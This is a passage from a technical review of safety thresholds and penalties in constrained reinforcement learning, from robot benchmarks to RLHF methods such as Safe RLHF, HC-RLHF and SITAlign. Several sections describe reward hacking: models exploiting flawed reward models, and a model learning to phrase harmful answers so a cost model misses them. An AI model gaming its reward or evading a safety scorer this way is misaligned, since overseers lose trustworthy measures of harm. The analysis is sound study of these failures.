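and a straight line of slope τ after that. As cost approaches the limit, the slope of the logarithm increases, up to τ. The straight line keeps the penalty finite if cost goes over the limit, where an ordinary logarithmic barrier would have no value.

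On the two routes, the slope has to reach 22.2 to stop the agent from always driving fast. At τ = 20 it never does, so the agent drives fast on every trip, as it does with a fixed penalty of 20. At τ = 25 the agent drives fast on 43.4% of trips, with a collision probability of 0.098 and a return of 7.74. The exact limit allows fast driving on 44.4% of trips and a return of 7.78. Larger values of τ bring the agent closer to the limit, so the designer can accept a slightly lower return to keep a small margin below it.

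*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey) uses a penalty curve that slightly rewards the agent for staying below the limit. The curve's slope is a constant η above the limit and fades as η · exp(g/α) below it. The paper states that any η at least as large as the optimal multiplier leaves the solution unchanged, but this does not hold in the two-route calculation. With α = 0.01, the agent drives fast on 43.8% of trips at η = 25 but on only 36% at η = 100. The larger weight makes the agent more cautious, which it would not do if the penalty applied only to violations.

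Another version rounds off the corner at the limit. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, apply the softplus function,

(1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βx)),

where x is the weighted violation. This is close to zero well below the limit and close to x well above it. A larger β makes the corner sharper. The weight on the violation follows the same update as a Lagrange multiplier, so P2BPO is partly a multiplier method.

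### Barrier penalties in robot benchmarks

Dey and colleagues compared nine algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. They trained each algorithm with three random seeds and tested the policies over 128 episodes. Of the five algorithms relevant here, two use multipliers, one with the ordinary update and one with the PID rule. IPO uses a logarithmic barrier, P3O penalises only violations, and P2BPO uses the rounded corner. The table gives mean return, with mean cost in brackets and a dagger where the cost exceeds the limit.

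| Task | Multiplier | PID | IPO | P3O | P2BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 983 (2.4) | 969 (2.3) | 1,175 (54)† | 797 (10) | 992 (4.4) |
| Humanoid, running | 1,496 (0) | 4,412 (0) | 4,210 (0) | 2,562 (0) | 4,632 (0) |
| Ball, circle | 675 (17) | 706 (25) | 734 (32)† | 575 (22) | 728 (25) |
| Car, circle | 1,223 (22) | 1,262 (27)† | 1,276 (41)† | 527 (17) | 1,275 (25) |
| Point, goal | 15 (20) | 8.4 (34)† | 22 (37)† | 6.2 (28)† | 12 (27)† |
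| Car, goal | 14 (21) | 5.3 (26)† | 24 (42)† | 10 (19) | 15 (22) |
| Point, button | 4.2 (26)† | 0.7 (23) | 12 (77)† | 1.1 (17) | 3.8 (24) |
| Car, button | 0.7 (41)† | −1.0 (39)† | 6.6 (143)† | −1.9 (23) | −0.2 (24) |

In seven of the eight tasks, P2BPO has the highest return among the methods that met the limit. Some of these wins are weak evidence about how to enforce a limit. On the humanoid task every method had zero cost, so the limit had no visible effect on the final result, and the large differences in return must come from how well each method learned to run. In the ant task, P2BPO's cost was less than a fifth of the limit. In the car-button task, its winning return was negative. The clearest evidence for P2BPO comes from the two circle tasks, where it had a higher return than the ordinary multiplier and its final cost was right at the limit.

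IPO exceeded the limit in seven of the eight tasks, in one case almost sixfold, so a barrier does not guarantee safety. Dey and colleagues explain that IPO assumes the policy satisfies the limit from the start, which is unrealistic for an untrained robot. A plain logarithmic barrier can keep an agent inside the limit, but it is undefined for an agent that starts outside.

The proactive method did better on four running tasks, with six seeds each. Here the comparison includes APPO, a multiplier method with an added squared penalty:

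| Task | Limit | Multiplier | APPO | IPO | Proactive barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 (259)† | 1,150 (249) | 1,096 (247) | 1,342 (239) |
| Walker | 333 | 2,785 (295) | 2,798 (336)† | 3,138 (344)† | 3,572 (313) |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 (467)† | 3,469 (460) | 3,966 (505)† | 3,752 (449) |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,303 (515)† | 3,373 (449) | 3,835 (476)† | 3,747 (432) |

The proactive barrier method met all four limits and earned more reward than the other methods that met them. But APPO ended within about 1% of the limit every time, so it controlled cost at least as precisely. APPO had a slightly higher cost than the barrier method on every task but earned less reward, which suggests it learned the running task less well. The barrier method also gives the agent a bonus for exploring near the limit, which may explain some of the difference.

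These limits are half the cost of an agent trained without constraints, and at least ten times the usual limit of 25. The ranking of methods can change with the limit, so the results may not hold for a strict one. The paper also states that its method has fewer total violations than Lagrangian methods, and that the gap grows forever. If violation means cost above the limit, this cannot be true in general, because neither method would exceed a loose enough limit.

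Hazra and colleagues tested their curve on three sets of tasks, all with a limit of 25. It had the fewest violations overall in two of the sets and slightly more than the best rival in the third. They set α, which controls how strongly the penalty favours safety, to 0.5, 1.0 and 0.1 respectively, and attribute the extra violations in the third set to the low α. On two running tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised return and led to frequent violations. The method's caution therefore varied between sets even though the limit stayed the same. The rival algorithms came from the OmniSafe library. If they ran with the same settings throughout, adjusting α for each set gave the new method an advantage unrelated to the shape of its penalty.

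Dey and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same settings for each algorithm on all eight tasks, but they recommend a binary search to find a good β. On the humanoid task, cost oscillated during training when β was 1 and fluctuated near the limit when β was 100, while 10 gave a better balance. Such a search requires repeated training runs, which is also Ramirez and colleagues' objection to fixed weights. The search is less of a burden if one β suits many tasks, and values near 10 gave similar results on the humanoid task.

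### A smooth function against a strict priority

A curved penalty can also do without an explicit threshold. Smith and colleagues compared several smooth functions with TLO in the small grid worlds built to test low-impact agents. Their most successful function, SFELLA, transforms the value x of each objective separately and adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.

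The function gives each additional unit of gain less weight and each additional unit of loss more. To offset a loss of 1 on safety, the agent needs a gain of 4.6 on the task. A loss of 2 requires a gain of 594, and a loss of 3 requires about 194 million. Although the function is smooth, in practice it rules out losses much beyond 2. Where this soft limit falls depends on the units in which the designer measures harm.

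The experimenters trained every agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. They then multiplied either the task reward or the safety reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 and trained the agents again. The score combines task performance with a penalty for lasting damage that the agents never see. The table gives the average score during learning, with SFELLA first and TLO second:

| Environment | Original | Task × 0.01 | Task × 100 | Safety × 0.01 | Safety × 100 |
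|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 / 1.8 | 5.5 / 2.0 | 6.4 / 1.8 | 1.4 / 1.5 | −3.5 / −0.5 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 / 27.1 | 26.8 / 27.0 | 27.9 / 27.1 | 28.7 / 28.8 | 18.7 / 14.6 |
| Doors | 4.4 / 3.9 | 3.7 / 4.1 | 4.2 / 3.9 | −0.6 / −0.5 | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| Sokoban (pushing a crate) | −10.3 / 10.8 | 10.9 / 10.8 | −11.0 / 10.8 | −15.0 / −15.0 | 3.8 / 10.5 |

SFELLA learned the breakable bottles task faster because it worked on deliveries and safety from the start, whereas TLO made slow and uneven progress on deliveries while it was still learning to meet its safety threshold. The advantage was mostly in speed, since the best smooth function and TLO performed almost equally well after training. But in Sokoban, SFELLA did far worse than TLO during learning.

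Smith and colleagues predicted that a smooth function would be most useful when rewards changed scale, because TLO's threshold suits one particular scale, but they found that the results did not support this. When they rescaled the safety reward, SFELLA was significantly better in six of 16 cases and worse in two. Rescaling the task reward barely affected TLO, because multiplying all task values by 100 does not change how TLO ranks actions. It can change how SFELLA ranks them, and SFELLA's Sokoban score fell from 10.9 to −11.0 as the task reward grew.

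TLO is vulnerable to a change in the safety scale. If the safety reward shrinks to a hundredth of its size but the threshold stays the same, damage that used to break the threshold no longer does. In Sokoban, TLO's score fell from 10.8 to −15.0 under this change. A designer who knowingly changed the units would change the threshold too, so the test is most relevant to designers who misjudged the scale of the harm from the outset.

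To test whether smoothness explained SFELLA's faster learning, the experimenters rounded the values to steps of 0.01 to 100 before transforming them. In the breakable bottles task, SFELLA scored 6.6 with safety values rounded to steps of 0.01, 4.1 with steps of 1, and 1.4 with steps of 100, below TLO's 1.8. This supports their explanation, but in the unbreakable bottles task, coarser rounding of safety values slightly improved the score. Rounding task values to steps of 100 lowered the breakable bottles score to −40, but this is weak evidence about thresholds. A delivery earns 25 points, so the rounding removes nearly all of the agent's reason to make one.

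Smoothness alone was not enough. When Smith and colleagues applied SFELLA to the individual rewards instead of the learned values, it no longer beat TLO in the breakable bottles task and did much worse in Doors. The steps created by coarse rounding also fall in different places from a good threshold. As Smith and colleagues point out, earlier work had tuned TLO's threshold to these environments, while SFELLA's steps started from zero. For Sokoban, however, they used the best reward scale they had found for SFELLA in the rounding test and left TLO's rewards unchanged.

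Their experiments also included a plain sum of the task and safety values, which amounts to a fixed penalty with a weight of 1. Multiplying the safety reward by 10 or 100 turns it into a fixed penalty with that weight. The scores for these versions can then stand beside those of TLO and SFELLA at the original scale:

| Method | Breakable bottles | Unbreakable bottles | Doors | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
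| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 1.48 | 28.76 | −0.47 | −14.97 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 5.61 | 28.72 | 5.75 | −14.95 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 100 | 6.05 | 27.42 | 3.95 | 10.86 |
| TLO | 1.81 | 27.09 | 3.87 | 10.76 |
| SFELLA | 6.54 | 27.99 | 4.38 | −10.29 |

With a weight of 100, the fixed penalty scored at least as well as TLO in all four environments, and it avoided SFELLA's failure in Sokoban. Dividing the task reward by 100 instead, which sets the same exchange rate, gave nearly the same scores. Choosing this weight required trying several and checking the hidden score, but TLO's threshold had also been tuned. The threshold therefore had no advantage over an equally tuned penalty in these four small environments.

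## How are thresholds used in training language models?

Developers of language models train another model to score how harmful a text is, and they put the threshold on that score. They do this because harm in text can't be counted directly, the way a simulator counts safety violations in robot benchmarks. The optimisation methods used in those benchmarks need few changes, but the threshold is much harder to interpret.

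### Scores learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, called the reference model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The language model then trains to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref),

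where x is a prompt, y is a response, R is the reward model's score and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. A whole response usually counts as one action, so its reward is also its return.

The reward model is a stand-in for what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes any such score as at best correlated with performance in use. Models trained on this score for too long have learned to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or to repeat rare word fragments that happen to raise the score.

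### Llama 2's switch between two rewards

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, used one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. A threshold decided which one counted:

- the safety score, if the prompt had a tag marking it as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, meaning that 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe responses scored above it. If the prompt had no tag, the unsafe responses above the cut-off received their full helpfulness score.

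This rule resembles thresholded lexicographic ordering but can rank responses differently. Suppose that, on an untagged prompt, a refusal scores 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness, while a harmful response scores 0.10 for safety. The refusal earns a reward of 0.05 and the harmful response earns 0.10. Thresholded lexicographic ordering would rank the refusal first, because only the refusal reaches the safety threshold of 0.15. On a tagged prompt, the reward is the safety score with no threshold, and the refusal earns 0.95, so much of the protection depends on the tags.

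### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* applied the constrained formulation to language models later in 2023. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

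The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and the labels fix its zero point. The predicted probability that a response with cost C is unsafe is σ(C), which is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at a cost of −3.

The researchers used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost to 0 in the first of three rounds of training and to −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, and 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Each round added new prompts and fresh labels, so the improvements were not due to the limit alone.

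The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one objective to the other, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both by less than Safe RLHF did, with GPT-4 as the judge. This result is harder to explain than the failure of fixed penalties in the two-route example, where the best policy tied with the extremes. The divergence term removes such ties. For any fixed λ there is exactly one best policy,

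π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β),

so in theory a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier gives the same model as the constraint. Either the right weight lay between the ones tested, or adjusting the weight during training helped the model learn. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* later went back to a fixed penalty to enforce its limit.

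### Stopping before a reward misleads

A threshold can also protect against flaws in the reward model. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for the "proxy point", the score beyond which a higher reward goes with worse text. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a real reply, and the other measured whether the intent, such as asking a question, matched that of the real reply. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other measures of wording and diversity.

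When the model trained on either reward alone, its evaluation score rose and then fell. The researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two proxy points, the values at which the score peaked for each reward separately, because the rewards are correlated and raising one also changes the other. A designer with several learned scores therefore can't find each threshold separately and expect them to work together.

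Moskovitz and colleagues proposed four ways to use the thresholds:

| Goal | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|
| None beyond the conditions | Equal to its proxy point |
| Stay close to the original model | At least its proxy point |
| Stay close to the original model | Equal to its proxy point |
| Maximise the weighted sum of rewards | At most its proxy point |

The first row is satisficing in Simon's 1955 sense because the model maximises nothing. The method in the second row can let one reward move past its proxy point while the model works on the other reward, whereas the method in the third row brings it back. The paper reports that constraints improved the evaluation scores, and it presents a search method that finds the proxy points in a single training run.

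Finding a proxy point requires at least occasional access to the true quality measure, and reward models are used because that measure is expensive. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the approach with a learned reward model and used a separate "gold" model as the judge. It estimated the proxy point several times and kept the most conservative value.

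### When very safe answers offset harmful ones

In the robot tasks, cost could not fall below zero, so a limit on the average also loosely limited the cost of the worst episodes. A learned cost can be negative, so a limit on its average gives no such guarantee, because negative costs can offset high ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls this "safety compensation" and gives an example with two prompts. If the responses have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

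A stricter limit on the average cost can still allow harmful responses. If half the responses have a cost score C of −10 and half have a score of 4, the average is −3, the limit Safe RLHF used in its later rounds. By the formula σ(C), each response in the second half has a 98% chance of being unsafe. The model can also offset harmful answers by becoming more cautious where it was already safe, so it may refuse too much on some prompts and too little on others.

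The researchers tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with its positive part:

E[max(C(x, y), 0)] ≤ 0.

No term in this average can be negative, so the limit holds only if every response has a cost of at most zero. RePO sorts each training batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains the model on helpfulness alone for safe responses, and on helpfulness minus a penalty for unsafe ones, so the model is not rewarded for making a safe response safer. The number of unsafe responses fell.

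A limit of zero on a quantity that cannot be negative has the same drawback as in the kitchen-robot experiment, since nothing lowers the multiplier. The limit also cannot strictly be met, because a language model gives almost every possible response some probability, however small. In practice, RePO works as a growing penalty on violations, and the paper claims safety only for "nearly all" prompts.

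Other work limits the shape of the cost distribution. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that replaces the limit on average cost with a dominance constraint. In its simplest form, dominance means that at every cost level, the share of responses above that level is no larger than in a reference distribution. If every response in the reference distribution has a cost of zero, the model with costs of −10 and 5 fails, because half its responses have costs above zero. Unlike the tail-risk measures used for robots, dominance checks the whole distribution, but someone has to choose the reference distribution.

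### High confidence in an average

Even an average limit can fail if the developer estimates the average from too few prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep some prompts out of training for a final test. On m such prompts, their method, HC-RLHF, computes an upper bound on the average cost,

U = mean cost + t · (standard deviation)/√m,

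where t depends on the permitted probability of error, δ. If U is within the limit, the developer can release the model. If not, the program returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may fall back on the base model. The probability of approving a model whose true average breaks the limit is at most δ, as long as m is large enough for the usual bell-curve approximation.

Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 10 and δ is 10%. With 4,000 test prompts, the mean cost only has to be 0.2 below the limit. Training adds a much larger margin because each update uses a small batch. With the scaling factors that Chittepu and colleagues recommend and a batch of 64 responses, the margin is about 6.9, so a nominal limit of 0 works like a limit of −6.9. The margin also grows with the spread of the costs, so training somewhat discourages a mix of very safe and very harmful responses.

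This hidden strictness may explain much of HC-RLHF's advantage over Safe RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two models' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless on 46 prompts and less harmless on 29, and more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. A fairer comparison would have given Safe RLHF an equally strict limit.

In 30 trials with the smallest of three models, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. This fits the guarantee, since 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't measure how well the test catches bad models. In another experiment, with one run per setting, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

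The guarantee still applies only to the average cost. If half of a model's responses had a cost of −10 and half had a cost of 5, the model would pass with enough test prompts. Adding prompts would only make the developer more certain that the average was −2.5.

### Applying the threshold while the model writes

Limits built into training are the same for every user. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* argues that acceptable levels vary between users and tasks, and applies them while a finished model generates its response. The method, SITAlign, leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters the probability of each next token, a word or part of a word. For helpfulness and harmlessness, each step works like this:

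1. The language model proposes ten tokens.
2. For each token z, the program samples ways of completing the response and scores them. This gives an expected helpfulness Q₁(z) and an expected harmlessness Q₂(z), where higher is better for both.
3. The program estimates a Lagrange multiplier λ for the harmlessness threshold.
4. It draws the next token with probability proportional to π(z) · exp((Q₁(z) + λQ₂(z))/β), where π(z) is the baseline model's probability for z.

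In a simple example, the baseline model gives two tokens equal probability. The first has a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −20, the second has 1 and −8, and the threshold is −12. With β = 1 and no threshold, the program picks the first token 73% of the time. To raise the average harmlessness to −12, it must reduce that to one third, which requires λ = 0.141. Because the threshold applies to each response as it develops, a harmless response to one prompt cannot offset a harmful response to another. Within a response, though, the threshold still limits only the average, so the program picks the riskier token a third of the time even though its harmlessness is below −12.

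Solving for λ exactly at every token would be too slow, so SITAlign uses a closed-form formula based on a quadratic approximation around λ = 0. Applied to the harmlessness multiplier alone, the formula gives about 0.009 in this example instead of 0.141, and the riskier token keeps a 71% probability. The formula also depends on where the scale has its zero. Adding 36 to every harmlessness score and to the threshold leaves the problem unchanged but changes the estimated λ. An operator can compensate by tuning the threshold until the responses are as desired, but the threshold is then no longer a guaranteed minimum for harmlessness.

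The researchers chose the paper's harmlessness threshold by experiment. Zephyr-7B, an open language model, answered test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. A reward model scored the answers between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 judged whether they were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring above −12 harmless. In the main comparisons, the researchers held the secondary objective to a 50% "win-tie rate" against a baseline model. The threshold that gave this rate was −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour, which was the secondary objective in another task.

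A win-tie rate of 50% is a weak safety requirement. A model meets it if GPT-4 rates its responses at least as harmless as the baseline's on half the prompts, even if they are less harmless on the other half. The requirement is also relative to the baseline, so a more harmful baseline makes it easier to meet.

The main baseline for SITAlign was MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of the objectives. The two methods were compared on three tasks: helpfulness with a harmlessness threshold, helpfulness with a humour threshold, and summary quality with a threshold on faithfulness to the source text. SITAlign did better on the primary objective in all three. Its win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher on PKU-SafeRLHF, presumably in percentage points, and about 10% higher on the humour task.

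MOD scored higher on the secondary objectives, so part of the 22.3-point gap in helpfulness comes from the tradeoff with harmlessness. To test whether a threshold is better than a weight, the researchers would have had to adjust MOD's weights until it also reached 50% on harmlessness. When they raised SITAlign's threshold, helpfulness fell, while the harmlessness win-tie rate rose slightly and then levelled off. This fits the argument that safety has a saturation point, but SITAlign may instead have been unable to reach the stricter thresholds.

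The theory bounds the shortfall in the Lagrangian, which combines helpfulness, divergence and the thresholds in one number. If the right multiplier is known, the shortfall is at most

α · D(ρ\*, ρ_ref) − β · h,

where ρ\* is the best policy over complete responses, ρ_ref is the reference model, α is a second weight on divergence, and h is the total divergence of SITAlign's token choices from the baseline model's. Estimating the multiplier adds at most Λ(β · L + b), where Λ is the largest size the multipliers can have, L combines two smoothness constants and b is the largest threshold.

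Neither bound limits how far a response may fall below its threshold. With λ = 0.5, a shortfall of 2 in harmlessness lowers the Lagrangian by only 1, so a gain of 1 in helpfulness cancels it. The second bound also doesn't change when the multiplier is estimated more accurately, because the proof replaces the estimation error with Λ. Another bound, on divergence from the reference model, assumes that no score is negative, but the harmlessness scores run from −36 to 0.

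### Grading harm instead of limiting it

OpenAI took a different approach with safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. Safe-completion training grades the response itself, and its reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Invented scores for a question about a dangerous chemical show the effect:

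| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General explanation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Full instructions | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The general explanation scores highest. A safety threshold anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9 would give the same result, but at 0.95 only the refusal would qualify, and at 0.25 the model would give full instructions. Using the product also penalizes a serious violation more than a slight one, whereas a pass-or-fail threshold treats them alike. OpenAI reported that models trained this way were more helpful than models trained to refuse and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that their remaining failures were less severe.

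Because the reward applies to each response separately, a safe answer to one prompt does not offset a harmful answer to another. Within a single response, helpfulness can still make up for some harm. For example, a fourth answer with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness of 1 would receive a reward of 0.70 and beat the general explanation. This trade-off is limited because no response can receive a reward higher than its safety score. But nobody has stated a level of harm that the finished model must stay below, so a developer who needs one has to set it separately and test for it.

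### What the number means on a learned scale

Thresholds such as a cost of −3, a safety score of 0.15 and a harmlessness of −12 have no common unit, and each is specific to one scoring model. Theoretical work still takes such numbers as given. For example, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) begins with a list of thresholds that "define minimum performance requirements".

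The zero of the scale may be arbitrary. Safe RLHF ties it to the crowdworkers' safety labels, but Chittepu and colleagues left those labels out and trained their cost model only on comparisons. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the costs for a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions about comparisons, even if the constant differs between prompts. HC-RLHF can therefore certify that an average cost is below zero even though the cost model's training doesn't make zero the border between safe and unsafe.

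A change in what users ask can also push a model over its limit, even if the model answers each kind of request as before. Suppose 5% of prompts are harmful requests, whose responses have an average cost of 8, and responses to all other prompts have an average cost of −2. The overall average is then −1.5, but it rises to 0.5 if harmful requests grow to 25% of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a stable mix of prompts, and that users may reword requests to avoid detection.

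The precision of Llama 2's cut-off also depends on the share of responses that are unsafe. If half of Meta's test responses were unsafe, the reported figures imply that the cut-off wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. At that error rate, if only 5% of responses were unsafe, precision would be about 30%, so most of the responses scoring below 0.15 would be safe.

Training also changes the responses that the scoring model has to judge. Suppose a language model writes 75 harmless responses and 25 harmful ones, and the cost model passes all the harmless ones and five of the harmful ones. About 94% of the passing responses are then harmless. If the language model learns to phrase the other 20 harmful responses so that they pass too, that share falls to 75%, even though the measured cost improves. Capping a flawed reward, as in constrained RLHF, removes the incentive to raise that reward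 past the cap. With a limit on a flawed cost, the model still maximises helpfulness, so it can raise its helpfulness score by giving harmful answers that the cost model misses. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces this kind of exploitation.

Safe RLHF addressed this problem by collecting new labels and retraining the cost model in every round. The cost model's accuracy at telling safe responses from unsafe ones fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third, after researchers began adding prompts designed to elicit unsafe responses. The labels were also uncertain, since crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only about two-thirds of the time.

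The crowdworkers' figure of 2.45% harmful responses is easier to interpret than an average cost of −3, so a rate of harmful responses makes a better requirement for the finished model. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are harmful, human judges would have to check about 300 responses drawn at random from real use and find none harmful.
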